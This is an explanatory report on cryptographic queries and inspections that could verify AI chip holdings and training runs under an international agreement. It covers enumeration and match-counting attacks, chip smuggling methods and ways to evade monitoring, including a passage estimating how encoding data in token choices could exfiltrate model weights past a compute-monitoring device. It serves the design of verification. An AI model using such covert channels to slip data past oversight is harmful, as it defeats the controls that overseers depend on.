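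WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram compare the phone numbers in a user's address book with their own lists of users and report which contacts have accounts. In *All the Numbers are US* (2021), Hagen, Weinert and colleagues tested how many numbers an outsider could check. On Signal, they used 100 accounts to check all 505.7 million possible US mobile numbers in 25 days and found 2.5 million users. On WhatsApp, they used 25 accounts to check about 10% of the numbers in 34 days and found 5 million users. They needed one laptop, a free app that supplied phone numbers for the new accounts, and a subscription to a service that changed their internet address. Telegram was much harder to search because it let each account check 5,000 numbers and then 100 more a day, so 20 accounts checked 100,000 numbers in 20 days.

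WhatsApp then improved its detection of large-scale attacks and Signal reduced the number of queries it allowed, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. But a few years later, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, checked 63 billion numbers from around the world and found 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts. They used five accounts on one university server, did not try to hide their activity, and checked over 100 million numbers an hour without meeting any effective limit. WhatsApp has since fixed the problem. States that agreed on a query limit would evidently need to test whether the software enforced it.

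Chips with 13-digit serial numbers would be harder to enumerate, since checking every possible number at 7,000 a second would take about 45 years. But the WhatsApp researchers also started with too many candidates, and they cut 646 billion to 63 billion, mostly by working out which number ranges Austria and Indonesia use. A verifier that knew how a manufacturer numbered its chips could narrow the search the same way. Long random serial numbers would prevent this, and so would a rule that the prover answers only about numbers the manufacturer has signed.

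Private set intersection does not prevent enumeration, and Hagen and colleagues point out that it makes the attack harder to detect. Because the protocol hides the questions, the party answering can't tell whether the other side has replaced most of its list since the last comparison.

### Counting the matches

A verifier can often work out which records matched, even when a protocol reveals only the number of matches, by asking about parts of its list. Suppose it has the serial numbers of eight chips, A to H, and learns that seven are on the register. It asks about A to D and gets a count of four, so the missing chip is among the other four. It asks about E and F and gets a count of one, so the missing chip is E or F. It asks about E alone and gets a count of one, so the missing chip is F. With 100,000 chips and one missing, the same method takes about 18 queries.

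Guo, Han and colleagues (2022) developed the first attacks of this kind in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. As *AnonPSI* (2024) explains, the attacker repeatedly splits the list in two and queries only one half, because subtraction gives the count for the other. The attacker can also save queries by using clues about which records are likely to match. For chips, these clues might include the model or production date. In a scenario based on Covid-19 contact tracing, Guo and colleagues identified an average of 25.9 codes belonging to infected patients in 135 runs of the protocol.

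Banning short lists doesn't solve the problem. A verifier could ask about 10,000 chips, then about the same list with one chip removed, and see whether the count fell. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon et al., 2026) describes a faster attack on protocols that merge two parties' lists without showing which records they share. The attacker splits its own list in half and runs the protocol once with each half. Only the other party's records appear in both merged lists, so two runs expose all of them.

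These attackers all follow the protocol. *Learning from Functionality Outputs* (Falzon and Tang, 2025) notes that cryptographers' definitions of security don't usually cover what someone can infer from the output.

### Rebuilding a database from inexact answers

Adding small errors to the counts may not protect the data either. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker who gets enough fairly accurate answers can reconstruct nearly an entire database. Their attack works even with simple questions about randomly chosen groups of records, according to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*.

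Suppose a register contains 10,000 chips, and the ones the army uses are secretly marked. The verifier may ask how many chips in any group are marked, and the prover changes each count by up to five. The verifier asks about many random groups, each containing about half the chips, then searches for a set of marked chips that fits all the answers.

A set of marks that is wrong about 1,000 chips will almost certainly fail this test within a few dozen questions. Even if the wrong marks are evenly split between the two kinds of error, they won't cancel exactly in a random group, and the predicted count will typically be off by about 16. In about half of all groups it will be off by more than ten, which is more than the noise could cause. With enough questions, only sets close to the true one remain.

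The prover can protect itself by adding more noise. The threshold is roughly the square root of the number of records, which here is 100. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes noise on that scale as enough to defeat efficient versions of the attack.

Yes/no answers expose a database more slowly than counts do. If any combination of the 10,000 marks is possible, the verifier needs at least 10,000 yes/no answers to be sure of identifying the right combination. A single count between 0 and 10,000 can reveal up to 13 bits, so the verifier might need far fewer counts. This is a good reason to prefer a hit/no-hit reply to a total when either would settle the question.

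### What the question reveals

The requesting state gives information away too. If it starts by asking whether its rival has more than 650,000 chips, the rival can guess roughly how many chips the requesting state's intelligence agencies believe it has. The rival may learn just as much from the questions it isn't asked. If it smuggles in chips by two routes and is asked about only one, it may conclude that the other is still secret.

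Police have a similar problem with phone companies. Phones on 5G networks use temporary identifiers, so police who pick up an identifier by radio have to ask the company which customer it belongs to. *P3LI5* (Intoci, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that the company can then tell whom the police suspect. The paper proposes a system based on private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a record without showing the database's owner which one.

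The most obvious way to do this is to download the whole database, which a state with a secret register would never allow. Modern methods use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), a paper on audits of AI companies, describes the usual method, in which the questioner sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the wanted record and a 0 everywhere else.

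Suppose a register has four positions containing 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means the chip listed at that position is present. To look up the third position, the verifier encrypts 0, 0, 1 and 0 separately and sends them. The prover multiplies each by the matching entry in its register and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 1. The verifier decrypts this and learns that the third chip is present. The prover can't tell which position the verifier looked up, because all four encrypted numbers look random and it has used them all.

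The method is slow for large databases because it uses every record. Police may need an answer within seconds during a raid, so Intoci and colleagues let them reveal which part of the database to search to get a faster reply. An arms control check could take longer, so states could probably use the full version. However, basic private information retrieval protects only the questioner and does not stop the questioner from learning about other records. Private set intersection protects both sides, so it is the better choice for comparing serial numbers.

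Neither method hides everything. *Bringing Private Reads to Hyperledger Fabric via Private Information Retrieval* (2025), for example, does not conceal the timing of a query or the size of the messages. A query that arrives the day after a shipment may be easy to interpret. A verifier could avoid this by sending the same number of queries every week, using dummy queries to fill any gaps. But if a query shows that a chip is missing, the verifier has to name the chip to get an explanation, and the cryptography then no longer protects the verifier's sources.

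### Logging questions that nobody can read

Hidden questions are also harder to regulate, because a prover that can't read them can't judge whether they are justified or notice that a rival is working through every possible serial number. Justifications and logs like those in the police system would therefore help less.

Sealed logs could solve part of this problem. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026), which concerns AI systems that search private documents, proposes recording each account's queries in a Merkle tree so that nobody can secretly alter the record. A verifier could similarly give the prover a commitment to each question and the reason for it. An auditor accepted by both states could then open a random sample, or the states could agree to open everything after ten years. The verifier would also have to prove that each commitment matched the question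 it asked, perhaps with a zero-knowledge proof.

Logs that both sides can read are simpler than sealed logs and work well for threshold queries. The prover would quickly notice if the verifier kept halving the range to narrow down the value, and the verifier would reveal little beyond its own estimate. The verifier would probably insist on a sealed log for queries about serial numbers, which it may have obtained from spies.

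Stated reasons are a weak defence by themselves. "Checking compliance" would justify all twenty threshold queries. The honest reason for asking about a particular chip might be that someone had stolen a shipping document, and the verifier would not want to write that reason down.

### Limiting the questions

If the parties agree on the questions in advance, the verifier can't work out the prover's chip count by repeatedly halving the range. If it may ask only whether the prover has more than 100,000 chips, and only once a quarter, it learns at most four bits a year. It learns even less if the answer is always no. The protection weakens if the parties keep changing the limit, since each new limit lets the verifier test a different number. Fixed questions also can't cover serial numbers the verifier discovers later.

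A query budget is more flexible. Five threshold queries of the verifier's choice would narrow the million or so possible totals to 32,768. Raguso and colleagues recommend basing a budget on the mathematical minimum number of queries that any attack would need, rather than on the best attack known today, because attacks improve. They also warn that one attacker can evade a budget by using several identities. A state can't easily create new states, but it can use its allies' queries, so a budget might have to cover a whole alliance.

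Even a small number of queries can be enough to catch cheating. If 3% of the chips that a manufacturer has sold to a country are missing from the country's register, a verifier that asks about 99 randomly chosen chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, and learns about only those 99.

Hagen and colleagues suggest a way to tighten query budgets even when users need to repeat their checks. The database owner keeps a small separate list of recent changes, and regular users search that list instead of the full database. The owner can then set a much stricter limit on full searches. If 0.1% of the database changes each day, this method cuts the number of Signal users an attacker can find by a factor of about 32. A chip register would probably also change slowly enough for this to work.

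Some medical databases set a separate budget for each person whose data they hold. Services called beacons answer yes or no when a researcher asks whether a genetic variant occurs in a collection of genomes. Someone who already has a person's genome can use a beacon to find out whether that person is in the collection, which may reveal that the person has a certain disease. Suppose the collection covers 1,000 other people, and the person has a variant found in one in 10,000 copies of the relevant gene. Since everyone has two copies, the chance that at least one of the others has the variant is 1 − 0.9999^2000, or about 18%. If the person weren't in the collection, the chance of getting a yes for three such variants would be about 0.6%, so three yeses are strong evidence that the person is included.

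*The Portuguese Beacon* (Oliveira, Sant'Ana et al., 2026) describes a service that prevents this by tracking how much each user could have learned about each person. With a minimum probability of 15%, for example, the service would allow the first yes in this case but not the second, which would reduce the probability to about 3%. The operators keep the real minimum secret because users who worked together could otherwise plan around it.

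A chip register could also deduct more from a user's budget for revealing questions, but it would have to refuse to answer once the budget ran out. The Portuguese service instead leaves the variant out of its results, as though nobody had it. In a chip register, this would produce a false no-hit, which would look like a violation.

### Random noise and exact limits

Random noise is a common defence for statistics, where a small error rarely matters, but repeated questions can weaken it. Someone who asks for the same total 100 times and averages the replies reduces the typical error to a tenth, unless the system stores its first reply and repeats it. According to Oliveira and colleagues, random answers make it harder to identify people through a beacon but don't prevent it. Raguso and colleagues report that some attacks on match counts still worked after the protocol added noise.

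A treaty limit makes noise much harder to use. Suppose the limit is 100,000 chips and the noise has a standard deviation of 2,000. A state with 99,000 chips complies but has a 31% chance of appearing to break the limit, and a state with 101,000 has the same chance of appearing to comply.

Noise that goes in only one direction would remove one of these errors and worsen the other. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) develops noise that can increase a number but never reduce it. With this noise, no state over the limit could pass, but compliant states near the limit would often fail. They could avoid this by staying several thousand chips below 100,000, in effect accepting a lower limit in exchange for secrecy.

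The two states would also have to generate the noise together, since a prover that generated it alone could pick a convenient value. Even then, a state that appeared to break the limit could blame the noise, and it might have to reveal its exact total to prove that the noise was responsible.

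## Could queries check how many AI chips a state holds?

A verifier could check how many AI chips a state holds by comparing the state's declared register with the manufacturer's sales records, with other countries' registers, or with the chips that inspectors find in a data centre. Each comparison reveals a different kind of cheating, but none can reveal an unrecorded chip in a building that nobody knows about.

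### Sales records

Private set intersection could show how many of the chips a manufacturer has sold into a country are missing from that country's register. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has already done something similar without the cryptography. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) since 2023. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000.

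The missing 50,000 are more than a third of the total. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch AI's own model allows that none of them may have gone to China. A comparison like this gives the number of missing chips without locating them.

Sales records also become less useful each time a chip changes hands. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Nvidia's records would presumably have listed those chips under the other customers' names. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, however often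 it changes hands. An international register would need something similar, or an honest resale abroad would look like a missing chip.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the chips into China. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed but did not get a number. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting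 chips and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit of computing capacity. The smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's AI computing power, enough for about 200 training runs of 10^25 FLOP each at the same time.

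Epoch AI's 90% range for the true figure is 290,000 to 1.6 million. It made the estimate in two ways. For the first, it added up the alleged cases of diversion, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up the result on the assumption that only about a quarter of the trade is detected. For the second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are encouragingly close, but nobody has measured what share of smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

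Public records show only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched about six months of Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS considers these figures a large underestimate.

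If Epoch AI is roughly right, the manufacturer's records list several hundred thousand chips under the wrong country. The parties to an agreement would have to correct those records before relying on them.

### Chips on two registers

Two countries could also compare their registers. A chip can't be in two places, so a match here would indicate a problem. One country might have sold the chip and forgotten to delete it from its register, or somebody might have copied a legitimate chip's number onto a smuggled one. A match might also expose a state that had lent chips to an ally while still counting them as its own. But the ally would have to register the borrowed chips, and two governments cheating together would leave them off the ally's register. The comparison is therefore better at finding mistakes and private smuggling than at catching a conspiracy between states.

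China would have a good reason not to declare chips that are already in the country illegally. Suppose a Malaysian company bought a chip and it is on Malaysia's register, but it is really in Shanghai. If China registered it too, the match between the two registers could lead American investigators to the company that diverted it. Leaving it out would break the agreement from the first day. The parties could avoid this problem with an amnesty for chips that moved before the agreement began. They could also reveal only the number of matches, provided they limited the repeated queries that would identify individual chips.

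### Sealing the whole register

A state has to commit to its whole register before anyone asks a question. Otherwise, it could add a chip as soon as it learned that the verifier knew about it. Arms-control researchers have worked out how to do this in a harder case, North Korea's nuclear weapons.

In 2019, Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed a way out of a long deadlock. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites and weapons at the start of any disarmament process. North Korea did not want to hand over what would become a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, it would write the complete list at the start but reveal it one site at a time:

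1. North Korea lays a grid over its map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or roughly a mile. This gives 151,200 points, and each has its own fixed place at the bottom of a Merkle tree.
2. It writes an entry for every point. Most entries record that nothing is there. The 100 to 200 entries for nuclear sites give the type of facility, its coordinates and its status. They also contain the hash of a second, more sensitive entry, which lists items such as warheads, missiles and plutonium.
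3. It adds two random numbers to the entry. One is its own and prevents anyone from guessing the contents. The other comes from the inspectors and proves that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving it.
4. It hashes the whole tree down to one code, short enough to write on a piece of paper, and gives that code to the United States.
5. As the talks progress, it opens one site at a time by handing over the entry and the 18 hashes that connect it to the code. Inspectors then visit the site and check that the entry is correct. The rest of the list stays sealed.

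The sealed list also helps test whether the declaration is complete. If the United States suspects a site is missing, it gives North Korea the coordinates, and North Korea has to prove whether it declared anything there. North Korea can't claim to have filed the site elsewhere, because each location has only one place in the tree. If the site is on the list, both sides can wait for a later inspection. If it isn't, inspectors visit to see whether anything forbidden is happening there. North Korea doesn't know which sites American intelligence has found, so it takes a risk with every site it leaves out.

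The method still depends on that intelligence, since the United States can challenge only the places it suspects, and each challenge reveals one of its suspicions. Inspecting sites in random order would give the United States more confidence about those it had not yet seen, but North Korea might prefer to start with the sites everyone already knew about. North Korea would also have to promise not to move weapons between sites. Philippe and colleagues suggest using satellites to watch for movements and tagging items during inspections.

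No government appears to have adopted the scheme, but researchers have developed the idea for objects that are counted one by one, as chips would be. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) considers a sealed inventory of warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a scheme that would give each warhead a cryptographic "passport" and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a state is within the treaty's limits.

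A chip register could replace the map coordinates with serial numbers. Thirteen-digit numbers would need ten trillion places in the tree, but the state could give one place to each chip on the manufacturer's list. Each entry might contain the site and the date of installation, with the owner's name sealed at a second level. Chips break and move, so the state would have to seal a new register every month or so. Philippe and colleagues propose that each new commitment include a hash of the previous one, which would stop the state from altering earlier ones.

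This much secrecy may not be necessary. Baker and colleagues consider chip ownership less sensitive than chip use, because a list of data centres does not help a competitor build a better model. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but the researchers point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments willing to do the same could exchange plain lists and avoid a lot of cryptography.

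### Reading serial numbers on site

Inspectors can use the sealed register to check a declared data centre. They choose chips at random and read the serial numbers, and the host opens the register entry for each one. A serial number with no matching entry is a warning sign.

The inspectors don't need to check every chip. If a fraction f of the chips at the sites is unregistered and the inspectors check n of them, then

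chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a state's chips are unregistered, a chip chosen at random has a 99% chance of being registered. The chance that 300 such chips are all registered is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one unregistered chip. The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 50,000.

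However, 1% of a million chips is 10,000, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 3,200. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 3,200 unregistered chips among a million, inspectors would have to check about 935. That still seems manageable, since they could spread the work over several visits.

Clerical errors would cause false alarms. If one registered chip in 1,000 had an error in its entry, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of finding at least one error.

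The formula also assumes that every chip has the same chance of selection. Suppose a state has 50 declared data centres and keeps all its unregistered chips in one of them. Inspectors who visit ten sites at random have only a 20% chance of visiting that one, however many chips they check at each site. The state must also be unable to influence which sites are chosen. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using a public random number generator to pick which missile silos a state must show to be empty, and the same method could pick data centres.

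Advance warning would defeat an inspection, because the host could remove unregistered chips before the inspectors arrived. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises an American bill on chip smuggling for allowing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

### Dummy servers and copied stickers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations, which no court had tested at the time. A company in south-east Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer, and the defendants and their associates had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped on to China. They filled a warehouse with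 thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. Before a visit from the US Department of Commerce, surveillance cameras recorded two men removing serial number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the replicas and their boxes.

If the allegations are true, the smugglers were trying to make missing servers look present. A state with secret chips could do the opposite, using stickers to put registered numbers on unregistered chips. Inspectors might notice if they saw the same number twice, but a small random sample would seldom contain both chips.

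A better check is to have the chip identify itself electronically. Some chips contain a secret key and can use it to sign a random message from the inspector, which a replica could not do. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Their method identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. It's unclear whether it would work on hundreds of thousands of chips, since even rare chance matches add up over many comparisons.

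### Asking a chip where it is

Chips that can sign messages can also help show where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a random message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays.

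The result could be a yes or no on whether the chip is near its registered site. The verifier would not have to learn the exact address, and the state would have less opportunity to lie than if it answered from its own records. But a chip that is switched off can't reply. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method shows little about chips while they are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when the alleged smugglers repacked theirs.

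CSET considers these timed checks, combined with inspectors following up on suspicious results, the best available approach. It expects this approach to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". However, it warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the checks' shortcomings.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that newer cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software uses signal delays and server data to assess whether chips are where they should be, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of Nvidia's total. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that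 the company shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone.

Congress may make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to verify chip locations through inspections, company statements or timed signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it.

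In late 2026, lawmakers were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. On the day Huang testified, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, relaying Politico). In November, the administration had already begun requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

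Avellar suggests that export controls could be used to test the tools for a future international agreement. The technology would probably transfer well, but the institutions would not, because CSET wants a third party certified by the US Commerce Department to run the servers, and China would be very unlikely to accept that for its own data centres. The two countries would need to run the servers jointly, and China would expect American chips to be subject to the same queries.

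### Data centres that nobody has declared

All these checks begin with a known chip or site. Baker and colleagues observe that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will look for that part and exploit it. If a verifier had a 95% chance of finding unregistered chips in declared data centres but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre, the state would build a secret one.

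In 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggested using satellite images, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence to find secret data centres. Electricity use is a good clue to large sites but not to small ones. A chip of the H100's generation uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking. A hundred thousand of them would need 140 megawatts, and a satellite could see the large power lines and cooling equipment required. The 3,200 chips needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would use only about 4.5 megawatts, as much as a few thousand homes, and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

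A state could also divide the chips among several buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect improvements in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, to make this easier. That is one reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to hunting for hidden data centres. The other is that few companies make advanced chips, so there are few places to watch.

Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement and rely more on information from people. A secret data centre needs people to build, supply and run it, and they might talk to a foreign intelligence service, report it through a protected whistleblower programme, or contradict one another in interviews. These methods need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work, because much depends on how many people know about the data centre and how loyal they are.

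The grid from the North Korean proposal could make such tips more useful. A state would commit to an entry for every point on its map, recording whether a data centre was there. A country as large as China would need roughly 3.5 million points, which adds only four hashes to each proof. A verifier with a photograph of a suspicious site could then name its location, and the state would have to either prove that it had declared the site or let inspectors in.

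### Chips from outside the tracked supply chain

Tracking chips from the factory works only if the verifier knows about the factory and its real customers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC's records would presumably have listed the front companies as the buyers. Comparing serial numbers would not have exposed the deception unless somebody had also investigated who owned those companies.

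China also makes its own AI chips. The sales records for these chips would come from companies under the authority of the state being verified, so comparing them with the state's register would provide little independent evidence. Inspectors would need access to the factories to count and record the chips themselves as they came off the production line. The United States would have to accept similar inspections at factories on its territory. Chips made before the inspections began would still be missing from the count, unless the factories had kept production records that the inspectors could trust.

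An agreement could also register the lithography machines that advanced chip factories depend on to print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. There are far fewer of these machines than chips, they are much harder to move, and ASML knows where it delivered them. Inspectors who knew how many machines a country had could estimate the maximum number of chips it could have made. If China began to make its own advanced lithography machines, inspectors would have to count those as well.

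## Could queries check a training run?

Fingerprints on file and serial numbers on chips remain available to search, but a training run ends and leaves behind only a model and whatever logs the developer chose to keep. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, don't show how much computing produced them, and a dishonest developer can write false logs. If a government asked a rival whether it had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, it would have to trust the rival's answer. A useful query would need records made during the run that the prover could not alter afterwards.

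### Recording what enters and leaves

One way to make such records is to put devices on a data centre's cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe how this could work:

1. Physical monitoring of the building ensures that its computers can communicate with the outside world only through certain cables.
2. A device on each cable hashes all the data that enters or leaves, in small batches, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
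3. The prover stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
4. Later, an auditor picks some of the hashes, and the prover sends the matching data to a secure checking facility.
5. Computers there hash the data again to confirm that it hasn't changed. They then repeat the computation that supposedly produced it and test whether it followed the rules.
6. Only the result comes out.

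The hashes act as a commitment, so the prover has to fix its account before it knows which parts the auditor will check.

This check of a training run has all five parts of a hit/no-hit query. The question is a list of hashes, and the answer is a pass or a fail. The two-stage matching rule requires the data to match its hash and the repeated computation to match the data. A failure leads to a follow-up investigation. The biggest difference from the police system is in the searchable records. Austria can search its own DNA database without help, but here the verifier holds the hashes and the prover holds the data, so neither can run a check alone.

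The verifier supplies the hashing device, so the prover will worry that it might leak secrets. An optical splitter therefore gives the prover a copy of everything the device sends out. The prover calculates the same hashes and checks that the device has sent nothing else. The splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres and contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it, and neither has to trust the other's chips. Nobody has yet tested the full design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

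The device is designed mainly for data centres that answer customers' requests. During training, most of the important data travels between machines inside the building, where a device on the outside cables can't record it. The device would not stop a secret training run, but it would make it hard to get the finished model out. Recording the training itself would take more equipment. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya suggests either drawing the boundary around the whole cluster or monitoring the much faster internal cables, probably by random sampling.

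### Re-running a sample

A hash shows that data hasn't changed since it crossed the cable, but not that the data came from the computation the prover declared. The checkers therefore have to repeat some of that computation.

Jia and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. Training involves a lot of randomness, so the sequence of half-trained models that leads to a finished one is hard to fake and can serve as evidence that the developer did the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated the method as needing research and development. Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found that four of the eight proposals for AI agreements it compared included cryptographic proof of training, and three included re-running declared work.

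*SciCheck* (2026), a system in which scientists check one another's training runs, shows how the sampling works. The developer divides the run into short segments and, for each one, saves a snapshot of the model at the start, a list of the data used and the weights at the end. It puts the snapshots into a Merkle tree and publishes the final code. A random number generated after the code is published then determines which segments to check. The checker loads a chosen segment's starting snapshot, repeats the training steps and measures how far the result is from the recorded weights.

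The number of checks depends on how small a violation the verifier wants to catch, not on the size of the run. If 0.1% of the segments are false, about 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The same arithmetic applies to chip inspections.

Storage is a bigger problem. At two bytes per weight, one snapshot of a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so a thousand snapshots would fill 810 terabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by letting the developer delete the segments that the draw did not choose. But the verifier could then not check a deleted segment if a whistleblower raised concerns about it a year later. States would have to decide how much storage to set aside for such later checks.

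Re-running can also miss a forgery. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might be able to fabricate records of training it never did and still pass the check, and that catching this takes further tests.

### Why honest runs can disagree

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

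AI chips keep more digits, but they add vast quantities of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Each training step starts from the weights from the previous step, so small differences can grow. An honest re-run may therefore end with slightly different weights.

One solution is to accept small differences. *SciCheck* compares the gap with how far the weights moved during the segment. In *OVIG* (2026), a similar system for paid training work, the customer publishes the permitted difference in advance, and the contractor gets paid only if every sampled interval passes. Choosing the permitted difference involves the same compromise as the matching rule for DNA profiles, but the DNA rule did not have to withstand anyone trying to exploit it.

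A loose rule could let a prover smuggle out a model. When an AI system writes text, it often chooses among several plausible words, and a re-run doesn't always show which word an honest run would have chosen. A prover could encode data in those choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, which is a word or part of a word. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days.

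The alternative is to make the computation exactly repeatable. According to Cankaya, the prover would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among the chips and how many examples it processed together. The checkers could then reproduce the rounding as well. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that exact repeatability slowed the training of a model with seven billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2% on eight H100 chips. The slowdown may be greater for larger models. Requiring every sum to happen in a fixed order currently cuts the communication speed between chips by 64 to 89% under one common way of dividing a large model among them.

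### A checking facility that both sides trust

The checking facility handles the prover's most valuable secrets, and the verifier has to be able to trust its results. Baker and colleagues suggest a cluster away from the prover's data centre, with two layers of security. The verifier would supply and guard the computers, while the prover would control the space around them and everything that leaves it.

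Cankaya would rather keep the facility inside the prover's data centre, so that the secrets never leave the site. The facility would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters would receive the same data, and no result could leave until they agreed.

Repeating AI work quickly takes powerful chips, which are too complicated to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes pairing them with a simple computer that its owner can trust. The simple computer gives the powerful chip the inputs but not the answer that the prover declared. A sabotaged chip then has no declared answer to copy, so it can pass only by doing the calculation. Imitating a rival's chips in software would avoid the need for such chips, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs around 10,000 times as much as running the real ones.

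Even a slow leak from the facility could matter. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion eight-bit weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. The prover would probably worry more about its methods than its models. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

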